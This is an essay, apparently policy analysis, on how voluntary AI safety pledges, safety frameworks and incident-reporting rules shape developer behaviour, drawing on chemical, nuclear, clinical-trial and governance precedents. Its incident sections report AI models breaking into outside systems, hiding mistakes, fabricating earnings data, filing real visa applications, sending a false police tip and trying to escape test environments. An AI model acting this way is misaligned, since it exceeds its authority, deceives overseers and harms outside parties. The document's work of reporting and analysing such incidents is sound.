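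A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove a breach. The companies never promised to publish proof, except in their commitment to public reporting, and they may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. That explanation is less convincing for rewards to outsiders who find flaws, since a company has to tell people about the reward if it wants them to report what they find.

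The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed in September averaged under 45%. This fits the idea that reluctant companies join later and do less, but there are other explanations. Promises about frontier models were a poor fit for some of the later group, such as Salesforce and Palantir, and Apple had only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The researchers also had no scores from before the commitments or for companies that never signed, so they couldn't tell whether signing changed companies' behaviour.

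### Missing and vague safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments are a clearer test because signatories agreed to publish a document by a fixed date. Twenty companies eventually signed, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still published no safety framework. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that leads to the same count. It names six companies with no framework, including Mistral and Inflection, and two more, IBM and Samsung, that had published something related but narrower.

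Mistral and Z.ai, two of the eight companies, still had not published a safety framework in summer 2026. Mistral may have given one to the EU's AI Office, since the EU code calls for that, but in Seoul it promised to publish one.

Publishing a framework doesn't commit a developer to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Most frameworks contained almost no commitment to look for dangers not yet identified, and none scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Seven had no provision for internal audit.

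These are demanding criteria for a young field, and the scores cover only what companies wrote, so a developer with a vague framework could still have a careful safety team. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best practice from each of the other frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Most developers could therefore have promised much more by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

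Much of the vagueness comes from phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which companies attach to serious steps like pausing development. A company whose framework says it may consider a pause can keep that promise by considering one briefly, without pausing.

### How a developer can loosen its promises and stay in

A developer that writes its own framework can also rewrite it. Suppose that honouring the original version lowers an unsafe developer's payoff by 4. If it can edit the text until honouring it lowers the payoff by only 0.5, it can sign, comply fully and change almost nothing about its models. Nobody can accuse it of a breach, and it still appears on the list of participants.

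Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become less specific or less demanding in later versions, without a clear justification. They caution that a revision can be legitimate, since a company may learn that a test it promised to run was useless. But many revisions come without a log of changes and reasons, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they improve a framework or weaken it.

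Several companies also measure the risk of their own models relative to competitors'. If one developer releases a dangerous model, another can argue that its own adds little danger. Each can relax its safeguards in response to the others and still truthfully say that it is following its framework.

Penalties for breaches may encourage hollow compliance. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company worried about the fine could test more carefully, or it could remove the promise to test from its framework. Lawmakers can block the second option only by specifying what a framework must contain or by requiring developers to explain publicly why they removed something.

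### Why shallow participation might deepen

Some people familiar with voluntary standards think this view is too pessimistic. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued that companies could violate the Seoul commitments without serious consequences and that binding law was necessary. A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries commented that breaking them is harder than it looks.

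A company that abandons a public promise looks hypocritical to its staff, regulators and the public. If it used the promise to sell products, customers may sue for deceptive advertising, and shareholders may say it misled them. Large organisations also find it easier to create a team than to get rid of one. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits signers to assigning roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work. A company that signed only for appearances may still have hired someone to run safety tests, and that person can now quote the published commitments in meetings to defend their budget.

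In terms of the earlier table, the expected penalty for a breach grows after the developer joins. A developer that signed when the penalty was 3 and planned to do nothing will start to comply once the penalty reaches 6, because it would lose the whole gain of 5 by leaving. Even an empty signature may then be worth having, because it makes it hard for the developer to withdraw later.

The delays at Google and xAI in 2025 offer some support. Critics could cite the promises both companies had made in Seoul, and both eventually published the missing documents. California and the EU have since made versions of the voluntary frameworks compulsory.

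Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is weaker evidence. Its six members took the top six places in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical reports that help members carry out their commitments, so joining may have improved their conduct. But the members are the companies with the most money and the most advanced models, and they might have scored just as well without joining.

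The case for deepening is strongest when a company has promised something specific. A vague promise gives employees little to quote and courts little to enforce. A developer that expects to be held to its promises can insist on vague wording from the start, as seems to have happened with the frameworks.

### Punishing breaches and leaving refusers alone

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models when voluntary commitments work. Two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and moves at speed s. An unsafe winner has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

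The payoffs are simple if one ignores the small earnings along the way. Counting the whole prize as 1, two safe developers get half each. An unsafe developer beats a safe one, which gets nothing, and collects the whole prize s times as fast if it avoids disaster, a payoff of s(1 − p). Two unsafe developers get half of that each. Both developers are better off being safe when

½ > ½s(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/s

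But unsafe behaviour still spreads when its payoffs against both kinds of rival add up to more than those of safe behaviour:

s(1 − p) + ½s(1 − p) > ½ + 0, which means p < 1 − 1/(3s)

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster is between them, developers race unsafely even though both would do better by being careful. Below 33%, risk-taking is better for everyone in the model.

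Han and colleagues then let the developers agree in advance to act safely. A developer may commit and keep its word, commit and cheat, or decline. One that keeps its word can punish a cheater by slowing it down, though this also slows the punisher somewhat. An outside institution can punish cheaters instead, but in either case developers that declined go unpunished.

When punishment slowed cheaters a lot and punishers only a little, developers who kept their commitments became dominant in much of the range where safe behaviour needed support, and cheaters did badly. When punishment slowed both equally, some developers who signed but did not comply survived, as they did in the chemical industry's voluntary safety code. Han and colleagues also tried punishing all unsafe behaviour without letting developers choose whether to sign up. Strong punishment then suppressed risk-taking even where it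 was beneficial in the model, and weak punishment left too much of it where it was harmful.

Letting developers decline helps because those that intend to take risks can say so openly. A careful developer then knows which ones they are and can punish only cheaters. This reasoning resembles Seidmann and Stein's argument about guilty suspects, although it comes from a very different model. AI pledges currently come close to penalising refusal instead of cheating, since a missing signature is easier to spot than a breach and the 2026 pledges set no known penalty for breaking them.

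The model is too simple to settle how governments should treat hold-outs. In the model, punishers always know when a partner has cheated, but detecting cheating is the hardest part in reality. A disaster also harms only the developer that caused it, when an unsafe AI system might harm many others. If the model included that harm, a 30% risk of disaster would hardly be a reason to leave a developer alone.

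Refusal also carries a penalty in the model. Committed developers take precautions only if their rival has committed too, so a developer that declines loses the advantage of racing against a slower, more careful one. Among real companies, a single hold-out would give its rivals a reason to cut corners. The EU's approach to companies that reject its code looks safer because the AI Office asks them more questions while their competitors' obligations stay the same.

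## How the penalty affects testing and honest reporting

A developer decides how many tests to run and can conceal only the results it has. A penalty for silence can therefore change how much a developer learns about its own models as well as how much it tells others. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) showed in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* that the effect depends on the disclosure rule, and that a duty to publish results can leave everyone knowing less.

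### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

For example, a developer might have a new model that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The model is worth 10 to customers if it is safe and 2 if it is unsafe. The developer doesn't know which it is, but can find out with a private test that costs 1. Customers value an untested model at the average, 6.

If developers must publish any result they obtain, and customers trust them to obey, customers will believe a developer that says it has no result. That developer gets 6 without testing. Testing would bring it 10 or 2 with equal probability, which averages 6, or 5 after the cost of the test. So it doesn't test, and nobody learns whether the model is safe.

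When publication is optional, a developer can test in secret, publish a good result and withhold a bad one. If customers still valued silence at 6, this would be tempting, because it would bring the developer 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 7 after the cost of the test. Customers expect this, so they stop believing developers that claim not to have tested, and they value a silent developer at 2. A developer that really hasn't tested can't prove it, so it has to test to escape suspicion.

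| Rule | What customers think silence is worth | Payoff from testing | Payoff from not testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish any result | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Publication is optional and customers trust silence | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Publication is optional and customers distrust silence | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Suspicion leads the developer to run the test but leaves it with 5 instead of 6. If the result only changes the price, the money spent on the test is wasted. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose what they know is better.

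Shavell distinguishes information that only predicts a product's value from information that can raise it. Suppose the developer can repair an unsafe model for 3 and make it worth 10. The developer then gets 7.5 by testing, even if it must publish the result, compared with 6 if it doesn't test. It therefore tests even without the pressure of suspicion.

But the prices in this example reflect only what a model is worth to its customers. If the repair costs 7, testing brings the developer 5.5 under a duty to disclose, so it prefers not to test. An unsafe model might also do 20 of damage to strangers, for instance by helping criminals break into their computers. Testing and repairing would then prevent 10 of damage on average and cost the developer only 0.5. When much of the harm falls on outsiders, as it could with advanced AI, the extra testing that suspicion causes may be well worth the cost.

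Developers also tend to have some idea of whether their model is safe before they test it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that when sellers already know more than buyers, a duty to disclose no longer produces the best outcome, and a voluntary rule can do better. Ignoring repairs, suppose half of developers have an 80% chance of a safe model, the other half have a 20% chance, and each knows its own odds. Under a duty to disclose, the confident developers test, because testing brings them 7.4 on average. Customers infer that an untested model comes from a worried developer and value it at 3.6. Testing would bring the worried developers only 2.6 on average, so they don't test, even though they have the most reason to. If publishing results were optional and customers valued a model without published results at 2, the worried developers would test too.

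Customers' expectations can matter as much as the rule. Suppose publication is optional and the test in the original example costs 3 instead of 1. If customers assume that nobody tests, silence is worth 6 and secret testing 5, so nobody tests. If they assume that everybody tests, silence is worth 2 and testing 3, so everybody tests. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, call a similar pattern among parties to a contract "expectation conformity", meaning that people tend to gather as much information as others expect them to. A widespread belief that serious developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons could therefore lead more developers to test, even without a law.

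### What has to hold for tests of dangerous capabilities

The case for avoiding a test depends on the developer staying ignorant of what the test would show. A developer can probably avoid learning whether its model helps novices make a pathogen, because finding out takes a months-long trial. But it can hardly avoid learning that its model is good at hacking, because that ability overlaps with the programming skill it sells.

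The result must also be bad for business. A model that finds software flaws is valuable to security companies, so its developer may be eager to measure and advertise that ability. Anthropic announced how well Mythos could hack, although export controls followed two months later.

A duty to publish discourages testing only if customers trust developers to obey it. If a developer could test and delete the results, customers would have no reason to believe it when it said it hadn't tested, and the outcome would be similar to when publishing is optional.

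Real developers also decide how hard to look for problems, while the example only has them choose whether to look. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, and found the three intrusions it announced in July, according to Fortune (2026). The review missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation of the incidents. They contained a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system.

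Anthropic had agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. It might never have found the fourth case if it hadn't been preparing for an outside investigator. A developer that brought in no outside investigator and searched less thoroughly would have had fewer incidents on its record.

Incident reporting laws can create the same problem as the duty to disclose in the example. A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, so one that doesn't look for them has little to report. The reporting threshold also affects what must be disclosed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said even the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

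### Blame for the developers that reported

In the economists' models, the silent seller pays the price. In autumn 2026, the developers that spoke up took most of the public blame.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, uploaded files to the public internet and, in one case, invented earnings data after failing to find the real figures. OpenAI also promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, said the company was doing this voluntarily because the industry had no shared standard for disclosure.

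A week later, *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) reported on an investigation that accused OpenAI and Anthropic of hyping such scares to win rules that only giant companies could afford. A developer that reports an incident can therefore face criticism for both carelessness and exaggeration. The accusation of hype has some force, because a story about an unstoppable model also advertises how capable it is, but it doesn't explain well why a developer would admit that a model made up financial data.

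Anthropic followed in October, telling the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model's task was to fill in a practice form, and that it found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. Another Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

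On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on these and other unintended actions. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the company withheld the organisations' names because some had asked it to, but said it had notified each agency.

The White House task force that grew out of the September accord responded the same day with a statement demanding that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force wrote. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" but specified no penalties. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power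 over AI developers.

The task force was right that the affected agencies needed to know. But its statement described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and named only the company that had come forward. Any developer that had kept a similar incident quiet received only a general warning. The European Union's questioning of OpenAI and Anthropic had followed the same pattern.

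The damage to Anthropic was limited, at least in public. Nobody announced a fine, and the company filed for a stock market listing later in October.

### Did other developers report more?

The task force's demand was only eight weeks old in early December, and nobody appears to have published counts of each developer's incident reports from before and after it. Without those counts, it is impossible to tell whether the demand made other developers more open or more cautious.

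The wave of reports began well before the demand. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's summer incident, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Other companies may have found it easier to report once OpenAI had, because a developer that admits an incident looks much less careless if its main rival has already admitted one.

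A count might not settle the question anyway. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not yet public. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm. A rise in reports after October could mean the companies were working through this backlog. Anthropic also restricted some of its models' internet access during testing, which should reduce incidents, so its reports could fall without the company becoming more secretive.

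Raw totals also make thorough developers look bad. If one developer runs 200,000 tests and its models misbehave in 1% of them, it has 2,000 incidents. If another runs 10,000 tests and its models misbehave in 5% of them, it has only 500. The second developer's models misbehave five times as often, but a reader who compared totals would trust it more. Anthropic avoided part of this problem in its report on Claude Opus 5.5 by publishing a rate. In experiments where the model could not otherwise complete the task, it tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs.

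The time between an incident and its disclosure would be a better measure of openness than the number of reports. The oldest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 dated from the previous October. Another useful measure would be how many incidents a developer reports before an outsider finds them.

Reporting remained largely up to the companies. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system but did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force's 120 days run until 12 February 2027. On 16 October, three federal agencies published guidance, which Hoefer describes as voluntary, on handling incidents during training. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes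 Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

### What aviation gained by protecting reporters

Aviation in the United States has long encouraged people to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and shares the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

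Denmark offers a clearer comparison of reporting with and without protection. A 2001 law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and shielded them from punishment for most mistakes they reported promptly. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers are very unlikely to have made 60 times as many mistakes, so most of the increase must have come from incidents they would not have reported before. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so protection can't explain the whole increase. Many of the extra reports may also have been about minor incidents.

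The US government may be moving in a similar direction. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the website of the software vendor Emergent, says the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. I would want to confirm this in an official document before relying on it.

AI developers who file reports would be harder to protect than pilots. There are so few leading developers that readers could often guess which one wrote an anonymous report, whereas a report from one of thousands of pilots is hard to trace. It also matters who receives the reports. After the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, developers may not trust a reporting system designed by a Pentagon official as much as pilots trust NASA's.

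Protecting companies that report incidents also excuses more than protecting employees does. An air traffic controller who reports a mistake keeps their job, but if a developer escapes liability, its victims may have to pay for the damage. One compromise would be to exclude serious harm from protection, as aviation excludes accidents. The visa applications, which caused little harm, could then qualify, while the Hugging Face breach would not.

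Confidential reports also leave the public with less information, because outsiders can't tell a developer that reports everything from one that reports nothing. The organisation that receives the reports could reduce this problem by publishing a list of participating developers without revealing what each one reported.

### Making silence cost more than candour

A developer that knows about an incident has a reason to report it when

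cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for concealment

Suppose a developer would lose 3 units through bad publicity and official questions by reporting an incident, outsiders discover 10% of concealed incidents, and the penalty for concealment is 20 units. The expected loss from silence is 2, so the developer says nothing. It would report if protection reduced the loss from reporting to 1, or if investigators doubled the chance of discovery. Being tougher on both those who report and those who conceal would not help. If both losses doubled, the developer would still stay silent because it would lose 6 by reporting and an expected 4 by concealing.

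Even a well-designed penalty for concealment can give developers a reason not to look for incidents. Suppose a developer loses 1 by reporting an incident and 5 if outsiders find one it never searched for. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding it, not looking has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from reporting. To remove this incentive, regulators would have to require a reasonable search or penalize a failure to look as severely as concealment.

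A credible penalty for hiding bad news would also make silence less suspicious. Marinovic and Varas (2016) found in *No news is good news* that firms volunteer less good news when they risk lawsuits for withholding bad news, because investors have less reason to fear the worst when a firm says nothing. If AI developers faced a similar risk, a developer could skip an optional safety announcement without looking guilty.

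The practical test is how officials treat a developer that reported an incident compared with one caught hiding the same kind of incident. The task force has not yet publicly dealt with a developer caught hiding one, so other developers can learn only from the experience of Anthropic, which reported its incidents and received a public rebuke.

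## What happened with voluntary standards in other industries

AI developers have been making safety pledges for little more than three years, which is too short to show whether pressure to join changes what companies do. Other industries have had voluntary standards for decades. Chemical makers, nuclear power companies, medical researchers, factory owners and companies listed in London have all adopted standards that the law did not require at first, and some of those standards changed conduct far more than others.

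### Responsible Care in chemicals

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care. As a condition of membership, companies had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes specified practices but not results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

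Most chemical companies did not join. Of the roughly 1,500 that King and Lenox studied, 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, although the members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants. A company outside the association gave up little, since non-members still benefit from a trade association's lobbying, as Nash observes in a chapter on such codes.

Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

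King and Lenox could check the results because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They used reports from 3,606 plants for 1987–1996, weighted each chemical by its danger, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than average for their type of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members.

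That second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The data contained no evidence that membership made companies improve faster.

Non-members began cutting emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, suspicion reduced pollution mainly among the companies that hadn't joined, and membership partly protected the others from it. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the new rules may have affected the two groups differently.

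Dirty companies may join a programme because they need its help, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey could make it cheaper for Dow as a whole to join, but it shouldn't directly change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes.

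With this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of progress. The estimate would be wrong if Dow's engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per worker, found an increase of 7–9%, and only in some of its calculations. It is safer to conclude that membership didn't reduce pollution than that it raised pollution by a particular amount.

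The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Using a second method, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66. One likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that companies had their own reasons to follow the safety codes. An explosion is hard to hide and expensive for the plant's owner, whereas few neighbours can tell that a factory is releasing 10% more solvent.

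By 2002 the association was replacing the codes, and it told critics that it had a modernised management system and a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to hire independent auditors. Two studies found no benefit from this requirement, though it addressed the most obvious weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

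The auditors checked that a company had a system for managing pollution, but the standard required no particular level of emissions. A voluntary programme also had less left to add. According to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

Responsible Care helped the chemical industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that after the program began, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. Members gained some protection from one another's mistakes without cutting their own pollution any faster.

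### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American nuclear companies also had a shared reputation to protect after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and press for improvements. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", which Barnett and King quote from Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute.

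INPO asks its members to let people from rival companies examine how they work. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official US report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the process at the time. About 20 inspectors visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. They prepared for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The inspectors didn't use checklists, because INPO feared that plants would focus on ticking boxes.

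INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every site's grade. Anyone whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The public never saw the grades, so customers could not draw conclusions from them. The executives understood reactors, so they could judge an explanation much better than most people who read a list of AI signatories can.

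Every US company that operates a nuclear plant has joined INPO, and their insurer gives them a strong reason to stay. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers damage to the plants, sees INPO's grades and charges less for the best sites. It requires plant owners to be active INPO members or show how they will get equivalent oversight. No company has left and tried the alternative. If one did, the insurer's board would quickly discuss ending that company's cover. The insurer pays for accidents, so it has reason to care about a plant's safety as well as its owner's membership.

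Even so, peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the case in a January 1988 letter, which an executive at the plant's owner forwarded to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Austin, 1988). INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and gave the plant the lowest grade a year later. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, but the plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift.

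*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. According to Pate's letter, the warning came instead from engineers the owner had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers told the NRC after failing to get the company's managers to act.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. An industry panel it convened criticised the owner's recovery plan, and Pate complained that the company had punished the operators while sparing head office. He asked the company to show his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and INPO might have achieved much less without the NRC.

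The nuclear power industry's record improved greatly. According to Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, a typical plant in the 1980s had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. Thirty years after INPO's founding, a typical plant had no such shutdowns and produced 91%, and radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

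Wallace had been a senior executive at a nuclear company, but a bigger problem with the evidence is that all the companies joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, attributes the improvement over the previous 20 years to several causes, including INPO, the companies' own safety culture and a strong regulator.

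A comparison may become possible, because some new companies are hesitating to join. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics said it wanted to know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors before committing, and that it would follow INPO's best practices in the meantime. This is reasonable, since INPO built its methods around large conventional plants. But the NRC is planning fewer inspections, and its chair justifies this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is much weaker for companies that have never run a reactor and have not joined the system that helped create that culture.

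Regulators have relied too much on voluntary schemes before. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating toxic coal ash after power companies adopted a voluntary plan for managing it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash slurry. In *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, the campaign group POGO accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of also leaving too much to industry, quoting an official who said in 1987 that it had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

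### Registering clinical trials

Medical researchers used to be able to leave a trial unpublished if they disliked the result, or measure ten outcomes and report only the most flattering one. In 2004 the editors of several leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if the researchers had publicly registered it and its main outcome before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling in July 2005 or later, and researchers had until 13 September 2005 to register older ones.

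Once a medical trial is registered, readers know to expect a result. If none appears, the researchers can't claim there was no trial, though they may have stopped it early for a good reason. Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI developer has run a safety test.

The editors refused to publish unregistered trials, whether or not they suspected the researchers of hiding anything. Researchers who ignored the rule lost access to the journals that mattered most to their careers and, for drug companies, to their sales. The policy increased registration quickly: Deborah Zarin and colleagues counted 13,153 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73% in five months.

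The editors also had to do the checking, and they did it unevenly. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) looked at 323 published trials in three fields of medicine and found that researchers had adequately registered fewer than half (147). Among those 147 trials, 31% reported a different main outcome from the one on the register. Anyone could have spotted this by comparing the paper with its register entry, but the journals published the papers anyway.

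Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found striking evidence that registration matters. They examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by one US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. The drop probably occurred because researchers had to name their main outcome in advance and could no longer choose it after seeing the data. New treatments are unlikely to have suddenly become so much worse.

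Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor the use of placebos explained the change. But standard care for heart disease had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and they had no unregistered trials from the same years for comparison. The change also began five years before the journals' deadline, so it is better evidence that registration had an effect than that the editors' ultimatum did.

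Researchers complied less well with a later law than with the voluntary rule, which carried a real sanction and had changed behaviour within months. The law, passed in the US in 2007, requires them to post the results of many trials within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government could fine offenders but hadn't yet fined anyone.

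### ISO 14001 certificates

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. A factory that wants a certificate has to set its own environmental goals, assign people to meet them and review its progress. The standard doesn't limit how much the factory may pollute.

Some factories have little choice about getting an environmental certificate. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain certificates within a few years. A supplier that refused risked losing a very large customer, even if its factory was clean. Elsewhere, factories without certificates have mostly carried on as before.

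Independent auditors check each factory, but the factory hires and pays them. The public sees the certificate and usually not the audit report.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) compared certified and uncertified sites among more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. The certified sites reduced their emissions more, even after the researchers accounted for past emissions, past legal compliance and the possibility that cleaner sites were more likely to join. According to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, Michael Toffel reached the same result with a different method, but Andrew King and others found no link between certification and lower emissions. Vidovic and colleagues also warn that several early studies relied on questionnaires. The people who answered them had probably helped decide whether to get the certificate, so they had a reason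 to say it worked.

The results may be mixed partly because a certificate is weak evidence of what a facility does after the auditor leaves. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities varied widely in how thoroughly they applied the standard in their daily work. Those that applied it well had better environmental performance than those that applied it poorly.

This study can't show that thorough application caused the better performance, since a well-run factory may be good at both. But it helps explain how certificates could improve performance on average while many holders did very little.

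### Britain's "comply or explain" rule

A committee led by Adrian Cadbury wrote the first version of Britain's corporate governance code in 1992, after a series of company scandals. One provision is that different people should serve as chair and chief executive. A company listed in London may ignore a provision, but the listing rules require it to say so in its annual report and give its reasons.

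A company pays no fine for departing from the code. Shareholders are supposed to read its explanation and decide whether to accept it. If they reject it, they can vote against directors or sell their shares. The Financial Reporting Council, which is responsible for the code, reviews samples of annual reports and publishes advice. It asks a company to describe the background, give a convincing reason for the departure, say how it will limit any added risk and, if the departure is temporary, say when it will end.

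Many companies have fallen well short of this. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 large companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies gave no explanation for about one in six of their departures from the code. Many of the explanations they did give were standard phrases that any company could have used. Investors seemed to care little about the quality of an explanation as long as the company was doing well.

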